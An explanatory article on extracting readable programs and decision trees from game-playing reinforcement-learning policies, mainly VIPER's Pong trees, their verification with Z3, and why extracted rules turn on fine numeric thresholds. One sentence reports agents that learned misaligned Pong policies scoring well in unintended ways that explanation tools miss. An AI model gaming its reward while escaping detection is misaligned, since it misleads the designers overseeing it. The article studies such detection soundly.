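# Extracting readable programs from game-playing policies: Atari, Go and the problem of low-level rules

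## What it means to turn a learned policy into a program

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts it to collect more reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation the agent may meet. For games such as Pong or Go, the policy is usually a neural network, a large arithmetic formula whose constants, called weights, come from training rather than from a programmer. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) used one network design for seven Atari games. Calculated from its layer sizes, the network has roughly 680,000 weights, and reading them all would not show a person why the agent moves its paddle up.

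One response is to train a second, simpler model on the network's choices, which researchers call distillation. The trained network is the teacher (many papers call it the oracle or the expert). The student is a program in the broad sense of any explicit set of rules that a person could in principle execute by hand, whether a decision tree, a list of rules or a page of code. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) lists several uses for such programs, including proving properties of a policy, detecting behaviour its designers did not intend, and finding out which inputs matter to a decision.

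### States, actions and Q-functions

For these purposes, a game is usually described as a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ and returns a reward. The next state depends only on the current state and action. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, applies this description to board games. The state is the position on the board, the action is a move, and the reward is typically +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw or any position before the end.

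A deterministic policy π assigns one action to each state. A stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action, and the agent draws from those probabilities. To compare actions one needs a further quantity, the Q-function. Q(s, a) is the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ Q(s′, π(s′)) ]

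Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward, E is the average over possible next states, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ at 0.99, a point in Pong that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.90. An agent with the Q-function of the best possible policy could play perfectly by taking the highest-valued action in every state.

Teacher networks for Atari are often trained with DQN or PPO. DQN, the deep Q-network of Mnih and colleagues, produces a network that outputs a predicted Q-value for each available action. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which produces a network that outputs the action probabilities directly. PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and a clipping rule removes the incentive to change the policy very far in a single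 update.

The difference matters for extraction because a DQN network's Q-values show how much worse one action is than another. Suppose its Q-values in some state of Pong are 0.80 for moving up, 0.79 for staying still and −0.60 for moving down. A student that stays still does almost as well as its teacher, but one that moves down has probably lost the point. VIPER, the 2018 method used to extract a 769-node decision tree that plays Pong, uses these gaps to give more weight to states where a mistake does more harm. A PPO network contains no Q-values, so applying VIPER to it requires a substitute, such as the logarithms of the action probabilities.

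### Atari and Go as inputs and outputs

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, into a standard test bed by adding a software layer to an emulator. The joystick has three positions on each of two axes, plus one button, which makes 18 possible actions, though many games need fewer. The Farama Foundation's current documentation page for *Pong* lists six: do nothing, fire, right, left, right with fire, and left with fire. Right and left are joystick directions, but the paddle moves up and down on the screen. The agent gains a point when the ball passes the opponent's paddle and loses one when the ball passes its own.

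The input can take several forms, and the choice strongly affects what an extracted program can look like. The Atari screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high. A single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so Mnih and colleagues stacked the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The network received 28,224 pixel values at every decision, and a rule about any one of them would mean very little to a reader.

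The console's memory is far more compact, at 128 bytes, and holds everything the game keeps track of, but it is not much more readable. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) point out in *OCAtari* that some games pack an object's orientation, offset and category into one byte, and that in Kangaroo the player's position depends on several memory values. Their software converts the screen or the memory into an object-centric state, which lists each object's category, position, size and colour. They trained agents on the x and y positions of the moving objects in the last two frames. Pong has three moving objects, the ball and two paddles, so its agents received twelve numbers. Across eight games, agents trained this way did as well as agents trained on pixels, or better.

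Most of the readable Atari programs depend on people having decided, before any extraction begins, what counts as an object and what to call it. A rule that mentions "ball_y", the height of the ball, is clear partly because of that decision. The decision can also leave things out. *OCAtari* treats fixed scenery as background, which does no harm in Pong, but a program for Ms. Pac-Man that receives only the moving objects cannot refer to the walls of the maze.

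Go has a much simpler input than Atari games and a much larger set of actions. The board has 19 by 19 points, each empty, black or white. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, the paper by Silver, Huang and colleagues on DeepMind's program AlphaGo, gives about 250 legal moves for a typical position and about 150 moves for the length of a game. AlphaGo's policy network takes the board as input and returns a probability for every legal move. The stones are already explicit in the input, so no one has to extract objects from pixels. But the raw input does not include the units Go players think in, such as connected groups and territory.

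AlphaGo and most of its successors combine a policy network with Monte-Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations before each move. The tree is made up of future positions and is not a decision tree. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the highest total of estimated value and a bonus, which is larger for moves that the network rates as probable and the search has seldom visited. When the simulation reaches a new position, the program evaluates it and uses the result to update the value estimates of the moves that led there. After many simulations, the program plays the move it visited most.

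Much of the strength comes from the search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rated the later AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 Elo, a scale on which a 200-point lead gives a player a 75 per cent chance of winning. The same network without lookahead reached 3,055. KataGo, an open-source program described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), follows the same design. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that KataGo's network alone plays at the level of a weak professional, and that searching with 512 simulations per move adds about 1,762 points, putting it more than 600 above the best human player.

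A program extracted from the network alone would reproduce the network's raw preferences, not the move that the full player makes after searching. Using the searching player as the teacher is not enough either. AlphaGo Zero's training already adjusts the network at every round to match the results of the search, and the network still ends up 2,130 points behind. A short program is unlikely to come closer. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, January 2026) presents QZero, which departs from the usual design by learning Go without any search during training. If a player of that kind also chooses its moves without search, its network is the whole policy, and an extracted program could in principle cover all of it.

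### Distillation into a decision tree

In the simplest form of distillation, the teacher network plays many games while the experimenter stores each state and the action the network chose. A standard learning algorithm then fits a simpler model, the student, to these pairs. The procedure takes little computation because the student only has to reproduce good play, not discover it. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, extracted their programs within a few minutes, and running the game took the largest share of that time.

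The student is most often a decision tree. Each internal node of the tree holds a test, and each leaf names an action. To make a decision, one starts at the top, follows the branch that matches the outcome of each test, and takes the action at the leaf. A minimal tree for Pong has three nodes, one test and two leaves:

```
if ball_y - paddle_y <= 0:
    move up
else:
    move down
```

Both heights are distances in pixels from the top of the screen, so the difference is negative when the ball is above the paddle. With the ball at 70 and the paddle at 100, the difference is −30, so the test holds and the paddle moves up. The 0 on the right is the threshold, the number that the test compares a quantity with.

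This test is oblique, meaning that it combines two input variables. An axis-parallel test uses only one, as in "ball_y is at most 83.5". A tree with only axis-parallel tests has to approximate the three-node rule with a staircase of separate comparisons for the ball and the paddle, and each refinement adds more nodes. A tree with K leaves has K − 1 tests and 2K − 1 nodes, so 384 of VIPER's 769 nodes are tests.

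Kohler and colleagues convert a decision tree into a Python program by rewriting each internal node as an if-else statement. This step is deterministic and involves no learning, and it produces a file that a person can run and edit. They also cite a 2020 result by Barceló and colleagues as a theoretical reason to prefer trees to networks. A computer can answer questions about why a decision tree made a decision in time that grows moderately with the size of the tree, while no comparably fast method is known for networks with several layers. However, a person may still be unable to follow a tree that a computer can analyse quickly.

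### Three aims that papers mix

An extracted program may earn as much reward as the teacher network, make the same choices, or be understandable to a person. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, though papers often pursue all three together. For example, in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for programs close to a neural "oracle" that drove a simulated racing car, and described the resulting programs as both human-readable and good at driving.

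Reward is the easiest to measure. Kohler and colleagues let the extracted tree play and divide its score by the teacher's. But the score reveals little about how the program chose its actions. Atari games are deterministic, so an agent can reach top scores by memorising a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page. Current versions of the games guard against this by randomly repeating the previous action a quarter of the time. Without that precaution, a fixed list of button presses could be fully explicit and match the teacher's score without showing what the network does in any given state.

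Copying calls for a different measure, fidelity, which is the share of states in which the program and the network choose the same action. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) computes it on 20,000 recorded decisions not used to fit the trees. Fidelity is essential to the paper's purpose because a proof about a tree applies to the network only where the two agree. The trees are very large, with about 1,800 tests per agent at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20. The paper presents counts of the most frequently tested inputs as an audit trail, which is useful but does not enable a person to follow the rules.

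A program can lose fidelity without losing reward, and it can lose reward despite high fidelity. Bellemare and colleagues note that pressing down does nothing in the game Beam Rider, so a program that presses down where the network does nothing loses fidelity but plays equally well. A program that agrees with its teacher 99 per cent of the time still deviates about ten times in a thousand decisions, and in a game such as Pong, one deviation as the ball arrives is enough to lose the point. Go provides an example from outside program extraction. Silver and colleagues trained one network to imitate human players and compared it with AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play alone. The imitator predicted human moves more accurately, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

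Understanding is the hardest of the three to define. Kohler and colleagues (2025) observe that the field has no agreed definition of an interpretable policy, so they use a notion that most researchers accept, simulatability, which is how easily a person can work through the model by hand. To simulate a single decision, a reader of a tree needs only the tests along one path. Simulating the whole policy requires every branch, and in this sense a very deep tree can be harder to read than a compact neural network. In their earlier paper, the same group state that transparency is not enough, since a tree can show every step and still have too many rules for anyone to understand. Some recent work therefore treats readability as a separate task. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) first distils the network into a tree and then prunes the tree in visible stages.

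Which aim should take priority depends on why someone wants the program. If engineers want a lightweight controller they can inspect and repair, reward and readability are enough, and it hardly matters whether the program works the way the original network did. If the goal is to find out what the network has learned, fidelity is essential. Delfosse and colleagues mention agents that learned misaligned policies even in a game as simple as Pong. These policies score well without relying on what their designers had in mind, and the usual explanation tools fail to detect the misalignment. A distilled program that happened to lose such a flaw would play better but would be less useful as evidence of what the network had learned.

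The three-node tree above is easy to understand because one comparison expresses an idea, "follow the ball". Trees extracted from trained networks seldom look like this. They tend to consist of many tests on closely spaced numeric thresholds, where the height of the ball matters at 83.5 and again a few pixels further down, for no reason that a player would give. The first question is where this fineness comes from, which might be the game, the network or the algorithm that builds the tree. The second is whether anyone can group the extracted rules into concepts that each cover many of them. "Track the ball" would be such a concept in Pong, as would "this group is in atari" in Go, meaning that the opponent can capture the stones on the next move. Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's play in human players' terms, such as territory, influence and ladders, but they recognised these ideas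 in its games and did not extract them from the network.

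## VIPER: a 769-node decision tree that plays Pong

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, the best-known method for turning a game-playing network into a decision tree. The name stands for Verifiability via Iterative Policy ExtRaction. The three MIT researchers wanted controllers that a computer could prove safe, and they chose decision trees because proofs about neural networks were very slow or infeasible at the time. Papers published in 2026 still use VIPER as a baseline, even when they aim to explain a policy to people.

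### Why recordings of the teacher are not enough

The simplest form of distillation trains the student only on states from the teacher's games. In Pong, a good teacher keeps its paddle close to the ball's path, so its games contain hardly any states where the ball is near and the paddle is far away. A student that makes a small mistake can end up in such a state with little training on what to do there, and its next action may move the paddle even farther from the ball's path.

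Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how quickly such errors can build up. If a game lasts T steps and the student picks a wrong action with probability ε in states from the teacher's games, the expected number of mistakes in the student's own games can grow as T²ε, because the first mistake may come at any step and every later step may then go wrong too. With T at 1,000 and ε at 0.001, the student makes about one mistake per thousand of the teacher's states, but the bound for its own games is 1,000 mistakes, one at every step, so it guarantees nothing. This is a worst case, but in some problems the number of mistakes does grow with the square of T.

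Their remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). In the first round, the teacher plays and the student learns from its recorded choices. In each later round, the student plays and the teacher labels each state reached with its own choice of action. A new student then learns from these examples and all the earlier ones. After the last round, the experimenter keeps whichever student did best in validation. Labelling is tedious for a human teacher, but a network can label thousands of states with almost no human effort.

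DAgger's guarantee limits how much more reward the student loses than the teacher to about uTε, where ε is now the error rate on states that the students themselves visited. Here u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can usually recover within a few steps, u is small and the total loss grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action can forfeit all later reward, u can be as large as T, and the quadratic growth returns. Cart-pole, a standard test problem in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, is such a case because the reward stops once the pole falls.

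### Weighting states by what a mistake would cost

DAgger counts every wrong action as one error, whether it loses the point or makes no difference. Bastani and colleagues used the teacher's Q-values to tell the two apart. Their version, Q-DAgger, measures a student's choice in state s by the reward it gives up:

loss(s) = V(s) − Q(s, student's action)

V(s) is the total future reward if the teacher plays on from s, and Q is the teacher's Q-function. Summed over the student's own games, these losses exactly equal the gap in expected reward between teacher and student. If control passes from the teacher to the student one step at a time, each step lowers the expected reward by V − Q in the state where it happens, and these reductions add up to the whole gap.

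This loss is awkward to minimise directly, since it depends on which wrong action the student picks. Q-DAgger therefore charges every disagreement with the teacher at the price of the worst action available:

weight(s) = V(s) − lowest Q(s, a)

In the earlier Pong example, with Q-values of 0.80 for moving up, 0.79 for staying still and −0.60 for moving down, the weight is 1.40. If the ball is travelling away and the three values are 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79, the weight is 0.01, so the first state counts 140 times as much. This weighting loses detail. Staying still in the first state is only 0.01 worse than moving up, but the student's penalty for it is 1.40, the same as for moving down.

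VIPER applies this weight to decision trees. In outline, the algorithm runs as follows:

```
D = empty dataset
student[0] = teacher
for i = 1 to N:
    play M games with student[i-1]
    label each visited state with the teacher's action
    add the labelled states to D
    draw a sample D' from D, in proportion to weight(s)
    train a decision tree student[i] on D'
return the best of student[1] ... student[N] in validation
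```

The first two lines have the teacher play the opening round because no student exists yet. The next three steps come from DAgger, and the student alone controls play from round two onwards. VIPER adds the sampling step. A state with a weight of 1.40 appears in the sample 140 times as often, on average, as one with a weight of 0.01, so the tree-building algorithm needs no changes to account for the weights. That algorithm is CART, a standard method from 1984 that builds a tree from the top down and, at each node, picks the variable and threshold that best separate the examples. The last line is needed because a later tree may play worse than an earlier one.

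Bastani and colleagues used the logarithms of the action probabilities for PPO teachers, which lack Q-values. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) instead weights each state by the margin between the network's two highest action scores. Both substitutes measure how strongly the network prefers one action, which does not necessarily match how much reward a mistake would lose.

### The bound, and a case where accuracy misleads

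For Q-DAgger, Bastani and colleagues proved that with high probability at least one of the N students satisfies

teacher's reward − student's reward ≤ T·ε + Õ(1)

where ε is the average weighted error in training and Õ(1) is a remainder that does not grow with T, apart from logarithmic factors. The factor u from DAgger's bound has disappeared, but the cost of mistakes has moved into ε, since each error now carries its weight. The new bound is therefore better only if the student is accurate in the critical states. It also requires a number of rounds that grows with the square of T, and a type of loss that decision trees do not have. VIPER borrows the idea without inheriting the guarantee, and a reviewer in NIPS's 2018 reviews of *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* asked for a discussion of what its shortcuts do to the theory.

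Bastani and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two ways of counting with a corridor. With small numbers filled in, the corridor has cells from −9 to 9, and the agent starts at cell 0 with 30 steps to play. The right-hand end gives a reward of 29.5, the left-hand end gives nothing, and a side exit at cell −8 leads down to a reward of 30. The teacher walks left to cell −8 and takes the exit. Suppose only two students are possible, one that always goes left and one that always goes right. The first agrees with the teacher in nine of its ten decisions, but it walks past the exit and gets no reward. The second agrees in one decision out of ten and gets 29.5. Ranking by accuracy therefore favors the student that always goes left, while ranking by lost reward favors the one that always goes right, because it gives up only 0.5 instead of 30.

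The example supports the exact loss better than it supports the weight VIPER uses. The corridor has a third action, down, which ends the game without reward in every cell that has no exit. The worst action is therefore equally bad wherever either student can err, so all those cells get a weight of 30, and "always left" again scores better, with one weighted error against nine. If the minimum covers only the moves a cell allows, the weights are as intended: 30 at the exit, 0.5 just before the right-hand end and 0 at the other cells where the students can err. Pong has no button that loses the game at once, so the problem is less likely there, but in a game with such a button the weighting could have very little effect.

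### The trees for Pong and half-cheetah

The teacher for the Pong experiment was a deep Q-network that chose its actions from the screen image. It won every point, for an average reward of 21.0 over 50 games. The tree received a few numbers extracted from the same images: the ball's horizontal and vertical position and velocity, and the paddle's vertical position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Bastani and colleagues call this a seven-dimensional state, but they list eight variables, none of which describes the opponent's paddle. At each step the tree moved up, moved down or stayed still.

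VIPER ran for 80 rounds of 10 games each and produced a 769-node tree that also scored 21.0. For comparison, Bastani and colleagues ran DAgger without the weighting. They limited both methods to trees between 4 and 16 levels deep and recorded the smallest tree that reached each reward.

| Reward in Pong | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as many points won as lost) | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
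| 21 (every point won) | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

VIPER's trees are between 4 and 27 times smaller. The table also shows that a tree with 127 nodes drops only about one point per game, and that winning that point takes a tree six times the size. Anyone who wanted a readable account of how to play Pong would probably prefer the smaller tree, but Bastani and colleagues needed one that did not lose.

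They thought the saving likely came from VIPER's focus on critical states but did not isolate the cause, and another NIPS reviewer asked exactly why unweighted errors led to larger trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) confirms that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's but reports that other trees offer a better trade-off between size and performance.

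Harder control problems need much larger trees. VIPER's tree for half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that has to run, had 9,757 nodes. The controller sets continuous forces at the joints, so each leaf gives numbers instead of naming a button as in Pong. The tree scored 4,014, about 96 per cent of its PPO teacher's 4,189. *DiPRL* (2026) reports that VIPER matched its PPO teacher on cart-pole but fell further behind on two other tasks. It scored 0.55 against the teacher's 0.97 on DoorKey, a small grid world with a locked door, and 164 against 283 on LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft.

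### Proving that a tree never loses

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees so they could prove properties of them, and their most complete proof concerns a toy version of Pong. A ball bounces around a field 30 units wide and 20 high, a paddle moves left and right along the bottom, and a wall replaces the opponent. Five numbers describe the state: the ball's position and velocity, each in two directions, and the paddle's position. The teacher network, which had 600 neurons according to Bastani and colleagues' slides, kept the ball in play for the full 250 steps in all 50 test games. The 31-node tree that VIPER extracted from it did the same.

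The ball can start in infinitely many ways, so fifty perfect games do not show that the tree can never lose. The proof covers every start by showing that a ball that starts in the top half of the field always returns there within 40 steps. The ball's vertical speed is at least 1 unit per step, so 40 steps are enough for it to travel 20 units down and 20 back up. Each time it returns, the same argument applies again, so the game never ends.

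A decision tree makes this claim easy to express in a form that software can check. Each leaf of the tree always gives the same action, and the ball moves in a straight line between bounces, so the game and the tree together follow a linear rule in each of a finite number of regions. Bastani and colleagues wrote these rules as a logical formula and passed its negation to Z3, a solver that searches for values that make a formula true. Any values it finds describe a game that the tree loses, and if none exist, the tree cannot lose.

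Z3 found one. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and can miss it. The original network did not lose from that position, though Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it lost from others. They inspected the tree, found a region where it took a clearly bad action, and added a node at the top that picks a safer action there. Lengthening the paddle by one unit also worked. After each fix, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

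A proof like this depends on the model of the game. An attempt to reproduce the result, also titled *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, started with a paddle speed of 1 because the original paper gives none. At that speed, no controller can reach some of the balls, and the paddle needs a speed of at least 1.5. The reproduction also confirmed an error a reviewer had noticed. The printed formula joins the rules for the different regions with "or" where it needs "and". Each rule holds automatically outside its own region, so the "or" version is true of any game. With the correction, the check worked on a considerably larger tree in about 38 seconds.

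### What a solver can check without a model of the game

Bastani and colleagues had no such model of Atari Pong, so they could not prove that the 769-node tree always wins. Instead, they measured its robustness, meaning how far the input values can shift before the tree changes its action. The tests leading to each leaf define a box of states. A program can calculate robustness as the shortest distance from the current state to a box whose leaf gives a different action. For five randomly chosen states, it was between 0.5 and 2.8 units, and each calculation took less than three seconds. Tree size mattered to them because it affected this calculation time, which was 36 to 40 seconds per state for the 7,967-node DAgger tree.

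For a network trained on the same variables, they used Reluplex, then a leading verification tool. It took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the last one after an hour. That comparison dates from 2018. Current verifiers run on graphics processors and handle much larger networks, but *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes neural network verification as an open problem.

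The proofs about cart-pole were weaker than the one about toy Pong. A tree with one test and two leaves earned a perfect reward of 200, and Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that it keeps the pole up, but only for the first ten steps and under a linear approximation of the physics. A perfect reward also did not make the controller stable in the engineering sense of settling at its target. To prove stability, Bastani and colleagues had to train another tree from a different teacher, a classical control algorithm with stability guarantees.

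Eight years later, in *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) extracted 21 cart-pole trees with VIPER and tried to verify them for 200 steps, where the earlier proof had covered ten. Their verifier starts with a box that contains all possible starting states and follows it through the game step by step. Whenever the box straddles one of the tree's thresholds, the verifier cuts it in two, and because each test concerns a single variable, the pieces are again exact boxes. None of the trees passed. The verifier is conservative, so a failed check alone does not prove a fault, but for 20 of the trees they also found actual games in which the controller failed.

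Three of these trees averaged at least 490 out of 500, and all three passed the old ten-step check. One failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting positions, so an ordinary thousand-game test would almost certainly have missed the fault. Testing had also missed a losing position in toy Pong, despite a perfect score.

Bastani and colleagues repaired their toy-Pong tree by hand and left automatic repair to future work. König and colleagues automated the repair by resuming training from the states that led to a failure. They tested this on trees trained directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher. On cart-pole, the average number of steps they could prove safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with at least 85.2 after the same extra training without those states. The average score fell from 496 to 423, and they could not prove any tree safe for all 200 steps. *Verification-Guided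 Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) similarly uses failed checks to find the necessary corrections, builds them into the controller and verifies it again.

### Easy to verify, hard to read

No one has to understand the tree to run these checks. The robustness program visits all 385 leaves of the Pong tree one after another, whether or not neighbouring leaves are related, but a person who wants to know how the tree plays has to find what those leaves have in common. Bastani and colleagues made clear that their goal was verification. They distinguished their work from the racing programs of Verma and colleagues, which aimed at interpretability, and the benefit they name for smaller trees is that they are easier to verify. Kohler and colleagues similarly describe VIPER as a method that lets its trees grow large without regard for interpretability.

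The two aims overlap when the tree is small. The toy-Pong tree has only 15 tests, and repairing it depended on people being able to read it and spot a bad action. The tree for Atari Pong has 384 tests, and the one for half-cheetah has 4,878. Given a model of the environment, a solver could still produce a losing game for trees of that size, but finding the faulty rule by eye would be far harder.

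## Why extracted rules turn on small numeric thresholds

VIPER's decision tree for Pong has 769 nodes, 384 of which are numeric tests, yet a player could probably describe most of what it does in a few sentences. Some of the tree's detail reflects the game or the teacher network, but much of it comes from the algorithm that builds the tree and the variables and units that algorithm is given.

### How CART picks a number

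CART, the algorithm behind VIPER's trees, adds one test at a time. At each node it takes the training examples that have reached that point and sorts them by each input variable in turn. It tries a cut between every pair of neighbouring values and keeps the one that leaves the two sides purest. A common measure of impurity is the Gini index:

impurity = 1 − Σ pₖ²

Here pₖ is the share of the node's examples in which the teacher chose action k. The index is 0 if all the examples have the same action and 0.5 if they are split evenly between two actions.

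Suppose the training data contain six states of Pong with the paddle at the same height. The teacher moved up when the ball was at 70, 76 and 83, and down when it was at 84, 91 and 102. Before any cut, the impurity is 0.5. A cut between 76 and 83 puts two "up" examples on one side, with an impurity of 0, and one "up" and three "down" on the other, with an impurity of 0.375. The average, weighted by the number of examples on each side, is 0.25. A cut between 83 and 84 separates the two actions completely, which reduces the average to 0, so CART chooses it. The scikit-learn library, which Kohler and colleagues used to fit their trees, puts the threshold at the midpoint, 83.5.

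Positions on the Atari screen are whole pixels, so the ball is never at 83.5, and any threshold from 83 up to just below 84 would produce the same decisions. If the sample had not included the state with the ball at 84, the neighbouring values would have been 83 and 91, and the threshold would have been their midpoint, 87, even with the same game and teacher.

More data narrow these gaps, but slowly. *Confidence sets for split points in decision trees* (2007) builds on a proof that the estimated cut approaches the best cut at a cube-root rate. Halving the error takes eight times as many examples, and one more reliable decimal digit takes a thousand times as many. This rate applies when a single cut approximates a gradual change, as it usually does when a tree tests only the ball's height but the teacher's choice also depends on the paddle. If the action flips at one value of one variable,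 the estimate improves much faster. The lower nodes of a tree are also fitted to fewer examples. With 100,000 recorded states, a tree with 385 leaves averages only about 260 states per leaf.

CART also adds tests that don't affect the tree's decisions. For example, a node might hold 90 "up" examples and 10 "down". A cut that separates 50 of the "up" examples from the rest lowers the average impurity from 0.18 to 0.16, but both new leaves still predict "up". *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* merges such pairs of leaves, which shrinks the tree without changing any decision. In the same experiments, cart-pole trees grew well past the size the task required whenever the limit of 1,024 leaves allowed it.

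### A diagonal rule cut into steps

Even with unlimited data, axis-parallel tests can only approximate the three-node Pong rule, ball_y − paddle_y ≤ 0. On a 160-by-160-pixel grid with the ball's height on one axis and the paddle's on the other, the rule's boundary between "up" and "down" is the diagonal. Axis-parallel tests produce only horizontal and vertical boundaries, so they approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

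If the staircase may be off by at most 5 pixels, each step can be 10 pixels wide, and crossing the grid takes 16 steps. The program begins like this:

```
if paddle_y <= 10:
    if ball_y <= 5:  move up
    else:            move down
elif paddle_y <= 20:
    if ball_y <= 15: move up
    else:            move down
...
```

The tree needs 15 tests to divide the paddle's position into 16 bands and one test on the ball in each band, for a total of 31 tests and 32 leaves. The oblique version needs one test and two leaves. Reducing the error to 2.5 pixels doubles the number of bands and requires 63 tests. None of the thresholds marks a height at which anything happens in the game, and a reader has to look at many of them together to notice the diagonal.

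The staircase gives the wrong answer on about 1.6 per cent of the grid, so its fidelity would be 98.4 per cent if all combinations of heights were equally common. But a good player keeps the paddle close to the ball, so the most common states lie near the diagonal, where all the mistakes are. A tree-building algorithm trained on many of these states can reduce its errors by adding more steps.

CART would not find such regular steps either. If the examples covered the grid evenly, its first cut would split one of the variables, say the ball's height, at 80. Among states with the ball at 80 or less, the purest next cut splits the paddle's position at about 51. Each later cut depends on the ones above it, so the spacing becomes irregular and looks more meaningful than it is.

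Movement causes the same difficulty. The object-centric Atari agents of Delfosse and colleagues receive positions from the last two frames, and the difference between them gives the ball's direction. If the ball moves two pixels per frame, a tree with axis-parallel tests has to divide the 160 columns into bands no wider than four pixels to tell left from right. That takes 40 bands and 79 tests. Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem by giving VIPER the ball's velocity as an input.

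The decision boundaries of real teacher networks can be slanted. Kohler and colleagues plotted the choices of a PPO network in Pong and found some boundaries parallel to an axis and others running diagonally. Their method allows oblique tests for this reason.

### The effect of units: a linear policy for MountainCar

An oblique test removes the staircase, but the numbers can still be hard to read. In MountainCar, a standard test problem, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb the hill on the right. The state consists of a position p between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity v between −0.07 and 0.07. Kohler and colleagues print a policy that calculates one score for each action and takes the action with the highest score:

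```
push left:   y0 =  0.969p - 30.830v + 0.575
do not push: y1 = -0.205p + 22.592v - 0.63
push right:  y2 = -0.763p +  8.237v + 0.054
```

This is about as short as a program can be, and someone with a calculator could work out any decision, but the nine constants make it much harder to see how the car drives. At position −0.5, close to the bottom of the valley, the score for pushing left is 0.0905 − 30.830v and the score for pushing right is 0.4355 + 8.237v. These are equal at a velocity of about −0.0088, so the car pushes left below that velocity and right above it, except above 0.067, nearly top speed, where it doesn't push. Roughly, the car pushes in the direction it is moving, which lets it build up speed with each swing.

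The switching point looks tiny because velocity is measured in units of track per time step. It is 13 per cent of top speed, and a person can picture the rule "push right unless you are moving left at more than an eighth of top speed". The units also make the coefficients misleading. In the score for pushing left, velocity's coefficient is about 32 times as large as position's, but position varies over a much wider range. Across their full ranges, velocity can change the score by 4.3 and position by 1.7.

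Not all of the odd precision is noise. Setting the two scores equal at any position gives

v = 0.0443p + 0.0133

so the switching point moves as the car does. At position −1.0, high on the left slope, it is −0.031, and the car starts pushing right while it is still rolling left fairly fast. At 0.3, on the way up to the goal, it is 0.027, and a car that climbs more slowly than that pushes left. One plausible reading is that the policy turns back early from a climb that is going to fail. "Push the way you are moving" leaves this out, and only at a position of about −0.30 does the car switch exactly at zero velocity.

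Rules extracted from Atari policies can be even harder to read, because the variables may lack names. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) gives a linear formula for a PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man with a constant of 7.37 and eight numbered variables, one of which has a coefficient of 2.77 × 10⁻⁴. The table presents the formula as an interpretable policy boundary, but readers can't interpret the coefficients without knowing what each variable measures and over what range.

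### Rewriting a ReLU network exactly as a tree

CART only imitates the teacher. A large class of networks can instead be rewritten as decision trees that make identical choices in every state. These networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z). Each neuron calculates a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

Orfanos (2023), in *Learning Programmatic Policies from ReLU Neural Networks*, gives a proof and a worked example. A small network has two inputs and three hidden neurons with these sums:

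```
z1 = -2.7*x1 - 0.8*x2 - 0.4
z2 =  0.2*x1 + 2.0*x2 + 0.6
z3 =  1.0*x1 - 0.1*x2 + 1.2
```

The output is −2.0 times the first neuron's value, minus 2.4 times the second's, plus 1.2 times the third's, plus 1.4. For the input x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.5, the neurons' sums are −1.35, −0.30 and 1.75, so only the third neuron is active and the output is 1.2 × 1.75 + 1.4 = 3.5.

To build the tree, Orfanos turns each neuron into a test of whether its sum is positive. Each test is oblique because it uses a weighted combination of the inputs. Three tests determine which neurons are active, and the inactive ones drop out of the output formula. On the path for this input, the formula simplifies to 1.2x1 − 0.12x2 + 2.84, which again gives 3.5. In a network with several layers, the same substitution expresses the later neurons in terms of the original inputs, with different coefficients on each path. If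 the network chooses between actions, a few more tests at the bottom find the highest output.

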